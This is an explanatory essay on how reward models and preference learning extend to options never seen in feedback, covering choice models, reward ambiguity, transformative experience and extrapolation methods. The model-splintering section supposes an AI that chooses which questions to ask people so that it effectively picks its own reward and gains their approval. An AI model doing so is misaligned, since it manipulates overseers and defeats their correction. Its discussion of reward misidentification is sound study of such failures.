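# How learned preferences should extend to options never seen in feedback

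## Learning preferences from choices, and what a new option adds to the problem

Preference learning means estimating what people value from their choices or ratings. Economists and transport planners have done this for decades and call it discrete choice modelling. They record how people travel to work, or which car they buy, and fit a model that predicts later choices. Daniel McFadden won the Nobel prize in economics in 2000 for developing the theory behind it. AI developers do something very similar when they train a language model on people's judgements of its replies. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the origins of this method partly to economics, and the two fields share their central formula.

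In both fields, a model often has to evaluate an option that the feedback never covered. An "option" here is anything a person can choose or rate, such as a product, a way to travel or a chatbot's reply. A planner may want to know how many people would ride an unbuilt railway, or a program may have to score a language model's reply that is unlike any that raters have seen. The problem is how a model should extend preferences learned from familiar options to new ones, and when it should not extend them at all.

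### From choices to scores

A choice is evidence of an option's worth, meaning how good it is for the person choosing. If a commuter takes the car when a bus was also running, we naturally infer that the car was better for that commuter that morning, everything considered. The evidence is imperfect because people make mistakes and change their minds. They may also value the same thing differently when they answer a survey and when they spend their own money, as Betancourt (2026) points out in *Discrete Choice Modeling*.

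Choice models therefore deal in probabilities. A model gives each option a score, which is its estimate of the option's worth (economists say "utility", AI researchers usually say "reward"). It then converts the scores into shares, where an option's share is the fraction of choices it receives from a given set of options. The most familiar rule for the conversion is the logit model:

$$\text{share of option } i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

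Here $s_i$ is the score of option $i$, and the sum runs over every available option. Suppose the car has a score of 2, the bus 1 and the bicycle 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the car 67% of trips, the bus 24% and the bicycle 9%.

The exponential follows from a simple account of how people choose. On each occasion, an option's value to the person is its usual value plus a random part, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Betancourt shows that if the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, with the same spread for every option, the shares exactly match the formula. The larger the random part, the closer the shares are to equal.

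Only differences between scores affect the shares. Adding 10 to all three scores above leaves the shares unchanged, so the car's score of 2 has meaning only relative to the other scores.

With just two options the logit model becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

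### Reward models

A reward model is trained on human or AI comparisons to score a language model's replies. Usually, a rater sees a prompt with two replies and marks the better one. Developers could ask for marks out of ten instead, but people seem to be better at comparing. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated legal work at three intended levels of quality and had practising lawyers assess it by pairwise comparison and by scoring against a detailed rubric. The ranking from pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended ranking. For rubric scoring, the correlation was 0.150, and the assessment took more than twice as long.

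Lambert describes the standard way to build a reward model. The developer adds a small linear layer that turns an existing language model's final internal representation of the prompt and reply into a single score. For each pair in the data, the program computes both scores and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the probability of the rater's choice. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability, called the loss. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen reply scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so the pairs that the model gets wrong have the largest effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

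The starting model can be large. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trains reasoning models, built its reward model on a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and went through the human comparisons only once because longer training gave worse results.

Developers use the finished reward model in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N: draw N replies from a language model, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. The language model itself stays as it was. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which spend extra computing power on each answer, often use related techniques. The alternative is to train the language model with reinforcement learning, so that it comes to produce replies with higher scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the usual objective as

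$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi$ is the language model in training. The KL term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from its starting point, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving.

Both uses involve searching for high scores, so they routinely produce unfamiliar replies. The set of comparisons stays fixed while training changes the language model, so the model's replies look less and less like the ones in that set, and errors in the scores become more likely. The KL penalty slows this drift but doesn't correct the scores, and training is meant to cause some drift.

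### What a new option is worth, and what it takes from the others

A new option raises two questions that are easy to run together: what it is worth, and which options it would take choices from.

Suppose the commuters' city opens a railway, and the planners somehow know its score to be 1, the same as the bus. The logit formula now gives the car 53% of trips, the bus 20%, the railway 20% and the bicycle 7%. Each old option must lose the same fraction of its former share, here about a fifth, because in a logit model the ratio of two options' shares does not depend on which other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

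Real commuters need not behave like this. Most of the railway's passengers may be former bus passengers if it runs alongside the bus route, or former drivers if it runs beside a crowded motorway. The planners cannot predict which will happen just from knowing how good the railway is. Betancourt calls such regularities substitution patterns, and points out that choices from one unchanging set of options cannot reveal them. The planners would need to have observed choices made when some options were missing or new ones had appeared.

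How much this matters depends on the application. A bus company that wants to know how many passengers it will lose to the railway needs the share of travellers who will choose each option. A best-of-N program only has to pick the best of the replies it is given, so the worth of each reply is enough.

### Why feedback alone leaves worth open

Worth has its own difficulty, which a small example shows. Suppose that replies have only two attributes, accuracy and length, each on a scale from 1 to 3. Raters have seen three replies: A, with accuracy 1 and length 1; B, with 2 and 2; and C, with 3 and 3. Their choices fit scores of 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. A new reply, D, has accuracy 3 and length 1, so it is as accurate as C and as short as A.

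Suppose further that a reply's score is a weighted sum of its two attributes. Three sets of weights give these scores:

| Weights (accuracy, length) | A (1, 1) | B (2, 2) | C (3, 3) | D (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

All three fit the feedback perfectly but give D different scores. D is as good as the best reply the raters have seen if they cared only about accuracy, and as bad as the worst if they cared only about length. Any two weights that add up to 1 will fit, including (2, −1), which penalizes length and gives D a score of 5. A best-of-N program choosing between B and D would pick D under weights of (1, 0) and B under (0, 1).

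Under every one of these weightings, raters should choose C over B 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time, so a million more comparisons among A, B and C would confirm those percentages and leave D's score as open as before. Feedback on D itself, or on another reply whose accuracy and length differ, would help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formally treats the general problem that several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, a constant added to every score cancels out of every comparison, including those with D. The choice of weights matters because it changes how D compares with the other replies.

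An ordinary test would not expose the problem either if the test replies come from the same source as the training replies. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has a low test error but leads to poor behaviour once a system optimises it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a well-known example from outside preference learning, the video game CoinRun. The coin always lies to the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. As long as the coin stays there, nobody can tell from the score which of the two the agent has learned.

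Real feedback is seldom as tidy as A, B and C. Raters choose longer replies disproportionately often, according to evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), but they also choose some short ones, so the data contain some information about length, though perhaps not enough. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired wrong answers with correct ones of similar length, and then with padded versions of the correct ones, nearly three times as long. An older model did no better than chance at the ordinary length but often picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward length, made the opposite error and did worse when the correct answer was padded. These models had different training data, so the result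 does not isolate the effect of the ambiguity in the table, but it does show that both ways of misjudging length occur in practice.

Eisenstein and colleagues come closer to a clean demonstration because they held the feedback fixed. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar replies, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point in the tasks that used human comparisons. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time. Several of the 16 may well have been about equally good, so a different choice need not be a bad one. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen replies markedly lower than the model that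 chose them. The models were small by present standards, though the gap did not disappear as size increased over the range they tested.

If the comparisons do not fix D's score, much of it comes from the language model on which the reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" the Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom". When the researchers trained their own pairs of models under identical conditions, more data narrowed the difference, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many were not enough with a third base model, Qwen.

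How a reward model computes the score also matters. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the standard design, which adds a linear layer to the language model, with one that derives the score from the probability the language model assigns to the reply. Both designs used the same data, training objective and initial language model. The probability-based design was usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated replies, but about as good or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. A developer who picks either design therefore makes an assumption about new replies, perhaps unintentionally.

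So any score for D rests on an assumption that did not come from the feedback, and it is better to state that assumption openly. Similarity-based extension assumes that similar options have similar worth, and scores a new option from the familiar options nearest to it. D is nearest to B by straight-line distance, which suggests a score of 2, but a similarity measure that ignored length would match D with C and suggest 3.

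Attribute-based extension assumes that worth depends on attributes in the same way for new options as for familiar ones, so the learned weights still apply. To choose among the weights in the table for D, a modeller would have to add another assumption, such as that length has no value of its own.

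## Settling what a right answer about a new option would be

An assumption about length can be right or wrong only if reply D has a correct score. The obvious standard for that score is the judgment of the person whose preferences the model has learned. But people judge the same option differently at different times, so a modeller has to decide which judgment the score should match.

### Three verdicts on one railway

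Suppose a commuter gives the car a score of 2 and the bus a score of 1. A railway opens, and after seeing posters of fast, quiet trains, she gives the train a 3. Then she looks up the details. The station is a long walk from her office and the fare is twice the bus fare, so she lowers her score to 0.5. A few months later, roadworks force her to take the train. She finds that it is rarely late and that she likes reading on it, though she still hates the walk, and she settles on 1.5.

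The Bradley-Terry formula gives her a 73% chance of choosing the railway over the car on her first verdict, 18% on her second and 38% on her third. A forecast of 38% could be far too low for the opening week, when most people have seen only the posters, but about right for the following year.

A model could be trained to predict any of three verdicts on a new option: the person's verdict at first sight, once informed, or after living with it. People who build reward models face the same choice. A rater who skims two replies and picks one gives a verdict at first sight. One who has checked the facts and run the code gives an informed verdict, and a user who followed the advice for a year could give a verdict based on living with it. Quick verdicts are the easiest to collect, but a reward model could predict them perfectly and still be wrong about what the replies are worth to someone who relies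 on them.

Living with an option can change a person as well as inform her. So although the commuter has the most evidence by the third verdict, we can't assume that this verdict is the truth and the other two are estimates of it.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul has made the best-known argument about such cases. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person deeply, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Her main example in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) is having a first child.

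On the standard theory of rational choice, a person chooses the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. People deciding whether to have a child usually want to go by what it would be like for them. Paul argues that they cannot know this. She compares them to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the physics of colour but not what it is like to see red, so she cannot tell whether she will find it blissful or terrifying. Any value she gives it is a guess, and Paul holds that a guess is not a rational basis for a choice, even if it turns out to be right. The same holds for would-be parents and for people who stay childless because of what they imagine parenthood would be like.

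Paul thinks other people's descriptions do not solve the problem. For example, hearing that Vegemite tastes rather like Marmite does not help someone who has tried neither of these yeast spreads. Rules for choosing under ignorance, such as taking the act whose worst outcome is least bad, do not help either, in her view, because a person needs values for the outcomes to tell which is worst. She allows that other considerations can settle the choice. Tourists offered a large sum to try Vegemite can rationally accept without knowing how it tastes.

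Richard Pettigrew and others have replied that a person can treat ignorance of her values like any other uncertainty. Suppose marmalade on toast is worth 1 to a visitor to Australia, and Vegemite is worth 4 if she likes it and −2 if she doesn't. If she thinks there is a 60% chance she'll like it, its expected worth is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1.6, which is more than the marmalade's, so she should try it.

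Pettigrew returns to this reply in *Transformative experiences and choosing when you don't know what you value* (2023), but he no longer thinks that expected utility is the right theory of rational choice. He now favours something closer to Lara Buchak's theory, in which each person has a risk function $R$ that adjusts the probabilities. When there are two possible outcomes, the value of a gamble is

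$$u_{\text{worse}} + R(p)\,(u_{\text{better}} - u_{\text{worse}})$$

where $p$ is the chance of the better one. A cautious visitor with $R(p) = p^2$ values the Vegemite at −2 + 0.36 × 6 = 0.16 and sticks to marmalade. So two people with the same beliefs and the same tastes can rationally disagree about an untried option.

Both calculations need the 60%, the 4 and the −2, and Paul denies that anyone can narrow such numbers down for a first child. But Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that resemblances to familiar experiences give people partial knowledge, which is often enough for rational estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects similar replies. Elizabeth Harman points to people who have helped bring up a much younger sibling. Zimmerman and Ullman's work suggests that someone who has never eaten a yellow grape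 can judge what it would be like from green and red ones.

Paul answers Harman that if some people already know enough about parenthood before having children, it is not transformative for them. This narrows Paul's argument, and such cases are common enough for the narrowing to matter. Whether an option is new still depends on whose experience one draws on. A preference model can draw on the experience of many people, including some who have tried what a given person has not.

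Pooling also has difficulties. Paul imagines Sally, who has always expected a child to make her happy but stays childless because the statistics on parents' well-being are discouraging. Paul finds it bizarre to set aside one's own feelings this way. Sarah Moss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, raises a more technical worry. If half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, then the overall figure is wrong for a woman who will decline an epidural. When an experience is really new, perhaps nobody knows which differences between people matter.

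Personal change is harder for a model to handle, because more data do not resolve it. Paul notes that a person might assign a negative value to having a child beforehand and a positive value afterwards. Pettigrew pointed out in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) that standard decision theory gives no guidance on which preferences to use. He thinks a person should use her present preferences in some cases, her future ones in others, and both in others. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he later proposed treating the decision as a social dilemma between a person's present and future selves.

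The commuter's railway is an example of this. If months on the train taught her that it is punctual, her later score of 1.5 corrects a mistake. If those months changed her so that she would now rather read than drive, her earlier score of 0.5 may have been right for the person she was then. Her recorded scores would be the same in both cases.

### Preferences that people make up when asked

The earlier verdicts have a different weakness, because people may not have a settled preference until someone asks for one. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the evidence, much of it from experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began in the 1960s.

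One of these took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips |

Both bets gain 9 chips on average. The gamblers split about evenly when asked to choose between them. When they were asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the chance of winning.

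The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They tested thirteen possible objections, with real incentives and with economists running the sessions, and the reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer lives but cost less. Other participants had to fill in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive. Judging by their figures, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic concludes that when options are complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list".

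To make "the verdict at first sight" on a new option a precise target, a modeller also has to specify how raters would be asked for it. Raters who compare two replies may give more weight to the most prominent attribute than raters who score each reply out of ten. A reward model trained on one kind of answer may therefore be wrong about the other, even if it has learned its training data perfectly.

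In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow*, Simonson (2007) argues that psychologists have overstated how far people construct their preferences. He thinks people also have stable, "inherent" preferences, even for things that do not exist yet, and that these matter most when people experience an object. If so, the verdict after living with an option should be the steadiest of the three. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), accepts that many preferences are stable but points out that construction can affect the experience itself as well as the prediction. The later market experiments partly support Simonson, since people in them did become consistent with repetition, feedback and penalties. But people may learn to be consistent under heavy penalties just for the occasion, so their consistency does not prove that they had the preference all along.

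### How people value a food they have never tasted

Neuroscientists at University College London studied how people assign a value to something new. They made 13 foods, each combining two familiar foods that the volunteers had never tasted together, such as tea-flavoured jelly, beetroot custard, and a smoothie of avocado and raspberry. Nineteen volunteers saw the combinations but could not taste or smell them. Another nineteen tried one sample of each. All of them chose between pairs of the new foods in a brain scanner, knowing they would have to eat one of their choices afterwards.

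The volunteers also had to imagine certain foods, one after another. This part relied on a group of neurons responding less strongly to something it has just responded to. Among volunteers who had not tasted the combinations, the response to tea-jelly was weaker just after they had imagined tea than after an unrelated food such as avocado. The researchers saw this in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, where activity also tracked the value of the food a volunteer chose. This suggests that people imagined tea-jelly by recalling tea and jelly together.

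The effect faded after the first third of the session, perhaps because the volunteers had by then formed an idea of tea-jelly in its own right. It was also weaker in the group that had tasted the combinations, although one of the two differences in the prefrontal region just missed statistical significance.

So people do something like attribute-based extension, but they don't seem to just add up the parts. The brain's responses to two ingredients became more alike in volunteers who would later pay more for the combination, whatever they thought of each ingredient separately. It is less clear whether the imagined values were accurate. Tasting the foods once made no significant difference to their average value in the imagining task, but the groups were small, and an average can stay the same while some people's values rise and others' fall.

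### When an AI's concepts stop fitting

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar problem for machines, which he calls model splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he explains that it happens when the concepts underlying a goal or reward break down. His example from physics is the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Physicists gave it up without having to discard all the physics that had relied on it.

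In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong describes an AI that talks to people and receives a reward when they click a button to say they are happy with the conversation. Later it learns to recognise smiles, and finds that in its past data people smiled almost exactly when they clicked "happy". The reward could therefore stand for clicks, smiles or a mixture. This ambiguity does no harm until clicks and smiles stop occurring together, as when some people smile but leave before clicking, and others are bored and click at random. The AI then needs to know which of the two the reward was about, but it cannot work this out from its past data.

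This is the same ambiguity as with accuracy and length, except that nobody could have listed the rival attributes at the start, because the AI had not yet learned to recognize smiles. Familiar attributes can also conflict for the first time. Armstrong imagines an AI that is both a social worker and a police officer. It has been rewarded for making people happy and for enforcing the law, but never in a situation where it could do only one of them. An AI can also change what an attribute means through its own actions. If it becomes powerful enough to influence what the law is, "enforce the law" no longer means what it meant in training.

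Some of these cases have no answer for the AI to find. Armstrong asks whether a program that prints "I am happy" forever is happy, and treats this as a judgement call about how to extend the word. He would have an AI follow people's broader principles, such as consistency and respect for the individual, and check with them along the way.

But checking with people has a limit. Suppose an AI can predict the answers to two questions, and those answers imply very different rewards. By choosing which question to ask, it comes close to choosing its own reward and getting people to approve it. The AI would not need to be superhuman to do this. Anyone who knew the results of the casino experiment could make the long shot look better or worse by deciding whether to ask people to price the bets or choose between them.

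### Five ways of being new

How much past feedback can reveal about a new option depends on what makes it new. An option can be new in five main ways, including several at once.

A near-duplicate is an option that people treat as almost the same as a familiar one. The yellow grape is close to being one for someone who knows green and red grapes. Its worth should be close to theirs, and the three verdicts should be close to one another, because the person has already experienced nearly the same thing. The risk is judging sameness by the wrong measure. Two medical replies that differ only in where the decimal point falls in a dose look almost identical, but one of them could kill the patient. Feedback helps here only if it includes options that differ in small ways that matter.

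Other options combine familiar attributes in a new way, like tea-jelly, or reply D with its high accuracy and short length. Feedback can show what each attribute contributes if the attributes varied separately in the past, but it provides much less information about how they interact. Someone whose past choices all confirm that they like onions and like mints may still dislike onion mints. To learn about interactions, a modeller needs feedback on at least some combinations.

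An option can also have more or less of a familiar attribute than anything in the feedback. Suppose a person gives tea without sugar a score of 1, tea with one spoonful 2 and tea with two spoonfuls 3. The simplest rule is that the score is $1 + s$ for $s$ spoonfuls, which gives a 7 for six. But the rule

$$1 + s - 0.1\,s(s-1)(s-2)$$

fits the three known scores just as exactly, because the extra term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. It gives tea with six spoonfuls a score of −5. Past feedback shows how the score changes within the range it covers, and perhaps whether the increase is slowing down near the edge. Where the curve goes next is an assumption, and the further the new option lies outside the range, the more the assumption matters.

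If a person has never tasted anything like Vegemite, its taste is a new attribute for her, and her past choices don't show how much weight she gives it. They can still help with the rest of the option, such as its price and the toast underneath, and that may be enough if the familiar part is so good or so bad that no plausible taste could change the decision. Otherwise the weight has to come from other people who have tried Vegemite, from its resemblance to something familiar, or from a guess. Forecasters had this problem with San Francisco's BART railway before it opened. The three verdicts can differ most when an option has a new attribute.

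Finally, a familiar option can appear in new circumstances. The commuter's car is the same car when roadworks block the motorway for a month, but her old choices overstate its worth during that time. A click on "happy" is also the same click when a bored person makes it. Past feedback can show whether an option's worth depends on the circumstances, but only if those circumstances varied and someone recorded them. The change can also be in the person, as when a new parent reconsiders a job that involves constant travel. A program that checks only whether it has seen the option before will miss this kind of novelty.

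## Judging a new option by the familiar options it resembles

Estate agents use similarity-based extension when they price a house from recent sales on the same street. (Resemblance also affects which options a newcomer takes choices from, but that is a separate question from its worth.)

To turn the idea into a method, a modeller first chooses a measure of distance between options. For replies that differ only in accuracy and length, straight-line distance will do. The modeller then needs a rule, which statisticians call a kernel, to convert distance into a weight. A common kernel is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance. It gives an identical option a weight of 1, an option at distance 1 a weight of 0.61, and one at distance 3 only 0.01. The new option's score is the weighted average of the familiar scores:

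$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\sum_i k(x, x_i)\, s_i}{\sum_i k(x, x_i)}$$

Here $k(x, x_i)$ is the weight of familiar option $i$ and $s_i$ is its score.

Reply D, with accuracy 3 and length 1, is at distance 1.4 from B and 2 from both A and C. The weights are therefore 0.368 for B and 0.135 each for A and C, and D's score is (0.135 × 1 + 0.368 × 2 + 0.135 × 3) / 0.638 = 2.0.

This calculation counts accuracy and length equally, and the modeller can't check from the feedback whether that is right. Suppose the modeller ignores length and counts each squared difference in accuracy twice. The distances among A, B and C stay the same, because accuracy and length always rise together in those three replies. But D is now in the same place as C, and its score rises to 2.7. If the modeller ignores accuracy instead, D's score falls to 1.3. Choosing a distance therefore raises the same problem as choosing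 weights did earlier.

The average has another weakness far from the data. If the accuracy scale is extended to 10 and reply E has accuracy 10 and length 1, its nearest neighbour is C, at distance 7.3, with a weight of about 3 in a trillion. B's weight is 400 times smaller, so dividing by the total gives C nearly all the influence, and E scores 2.998. E gets almost the same score as C despite barely resembling it. The tiny total weight was the only sign of how weak the resemblance is, and dividing by it removes that information.

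### Case-based decision theory

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a whole theory of choice on resemblance. It is meant for situations so unfamiliar that people cannot list everything that might happen, let alone give each possibility a probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed that people instead remember cases, each consisting of a problem, an act and a result. They value an act $a$ in the current problem $p$ by how well it turned out in similar problems:

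$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r)} s(p,q)\, u(r)$$

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which the person chose $a$. The similarity $s(p,q)$ between the current problem and the past one lies between 0 and 1, and $u(r)$ is how good the result was.

Suppose a commuter wakes up to snow. She once drove in heavy rain, which she considers 0.6 similar to today, and the result was worth 2. She once took the bus on an icy morning, which she considers 0.9 similar, and the result was worth −1. The car's value is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the bus's is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9.

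The commuter has never taken the new railway, so its sum has no terms and its value is zero. In *Case-Based Optimization* (1996), Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret this zero as the person's aspiration level, the result she counts on by default. As long as driving has a positive value, she keeps driving and never tries the railway, however good it is. They make the aspiration level explicit by replacing $u(r)$ with $u(r) - H$. If she raises $H$ from 0 to 3, the car's value drops to 0.6 × (2 − 3) = −0.6 and the bus's drops even further, so she takes the railway without having learned anything about it.

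They also prove that adjusting the aspiration level $H$ by a suitable rule can solve this problem when the same choice comes up repeatedly. The person gradually moves $H$ towards the best average result so far, but sometimes sets it higher, doing so less and less often. In the long run she will choose the best option almost every time. This is little help when people make a choice only once, or when a bad trial would be a disaster.

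Two years after the original theory, in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1997), Gilboa and Schmeidler acknowledged that giving every untried act a zero is not very plausible. It would make a house buyer just as likely to buy in a neighbourhood she does not know as in one where she used to own a house. The new version therefore compares whole pairs of problem and act:

$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,b,r)} s\big((p,a),(q,b)\big)\, u(r)$$

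The sum now includes cases in which the person chose some other act, $b$. If the commuter remembers a good tram ride in the snow, that memory raises the railway's value. An act unlike anything she remembers still gets a value near zero, because all the similarities are small and the sum is not divided by their total. But the sum also grows with the number of similar cases, so a mediocre act with a long record can beat a better one with a short record. An averaged variant of the original theory avoids this.

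In their 1997 paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler also show how, in principle, to find someone's similarity function by asking what she would choose if her past acts had turned out differently. This works only if her answers are consistent in certain ways. For example, if she would choose one act over another given either of two histories, she must also choose it given the two added together. Gilboa and Schmeidler think this requirement is sensible in some cases but concede that it may fail in others.

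### Gaussian processes

Gaussian-process regression, a standard statistical method, uses similar cases where there are some and a default value where there are none. It treats the unknown scores as random quantities, and assumes that the more two options resemble each other, the more strongly their scores are correlated. Before any feedback, every option has the same expected score $m$, the prior mean. When B turns out better than expected, the expected scores of options like B go up as well. After all the feedback, the expected score of a new option $x$ is

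$$m + \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{s} - m)$$

where $\mathbf{k}$ lists the kernel's values between $x$ and each familiar option, $\mathbf{s}$ lists the familiar scores, $K$ contains the kernel's values among the familiar options, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the feedback. Multiplying by the inverse matrix prevents double counting. If the feedback has little noise, ten copies of B have hardly more influence than one. The method also gives each score a variance, which rises with distance from the data and can serve as a warning.

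With the same kernel as before and no noise, D's score simplifies to $m + 0.37(2 - m)$. Once B's score is known, A and C add nothing. If the prior mean is 2, the average of the familiar scores, D scores 2.0. If it is 0, D scores only 0.7. For E the data have practically no influence, and the score is just the prior mean:

| Method | D (3, 1) | E (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 2.0 | 3.0 |
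| Gaussian process, prior mean 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian process, prior mean 0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The prior mean influences the scores of options unlike the familiar ones more than the scores of options close to them, so it does not cancel out of comparisons as a constant added to every score would. A modeller who leaves it at a program's default of zero may unintentionally assume that unfamiliar options are bad.

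### How people search among untried options

People seem to use resemblance in a similar way. In *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2018) had 241 people play a game with up to 121 tiles. Clicking a tile revealed how many points it was worth, and nearby tiles tended to have similar values. According to *How Humans and Machines Navigate Complex Situations*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, players had far fewer clicks than tiles, so they had to guess where the high-value tiles were.

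The researchers compared 27 models of how players chose. One group of models learned about each tile separately, so they rated all unopened tiles equally. Another used a Gaussian process to extend what a player had seen to nearby tiles. The model that best explained people's choices used a Gaussian process and added a bonus for uncertainty, scoring each tile by its expected value plus about half its standard deviation. Players were therefore drawn to tiles they knew little about.

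Players also generalised too narrowly. The correlation between neighbouring tiles was 0.88 in the smoother of two kinds of grid and 0.61 in the rougher kind, but they behaved as if it were about 0.4 in both. In simulations, however, assuming too little resemblance could bring higher rewards, especially in the first few clicks.

In the last experiment, each tile stood for a plot in a field of wheat, lemons or some other crop, and its value came from real crop yields. People's narrow generalisation was again close to the best setting. However, Wu and colleagues used only fields in which neighbouring plots had similar yields, so the experiment shows that people can use resemblance when it is informative, but not how often it is informative. The players also did not have to work out what counted as close, because they could see the tiles' positions on the screen. The same model can use any other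 features in place of position, as *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* points out, but then someone has to choose them.

### Neural networks far from their training data

Most neural networks have no explicit kernel or prior mean, so it is less clear what they do with a remote input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions often drifted towards a constant, roughly the best prediction a network could make without using the input, such as the average of the training labels. The usual belief had been that networks behave erratically on such inputs and are often confidently wrong. The pattern held across eight datasets, mostly of images, with changes such as added blur, drawings in place of photographs, and reviews by different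 customers.

Their explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to only a few patterns, which the training inputs contain. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's built-in constants, which add up to something close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

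Kang and colleagues used this tendency to make a network abstain. The network could assign each picture to one of ten classes or abstain, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained it to predict the reward for each action, then chose the action with the highest prediction. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, which learned only to name the right class, almost never abstained and received much less reward on noisy pictures.

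The caution came from the rewards. If the penalty for a wrong answer had been only 0.1, a blind guess would have earned an average reward of 0.01, and drifting towards the constant would have made the network guess.

If the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons drift to a constant on strange replies, the theory does not determine what that constant is. When every reply has the same score, the Bradley-Terry formula gives 50% for each pair, whatever that score is. The constant could therefore be higher or lower than the score of a good familiar reply.

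In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, a later study of language models, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score whether answers to factual questions were correct. All the reward models were trained on the same balance of right and wrong answers to familiar questions. For questions beyond the underlying model's knowledge, one version was trained only on right answers and another only on wrong ones. On new questions beyond that knowledge, the first version's scores moved towards "correct" and the second's towards "incorrect". The labels of the unfamiliar training examples therefore determined the default score for unfamiliar questions, and a developer can change that default by changing those labels.

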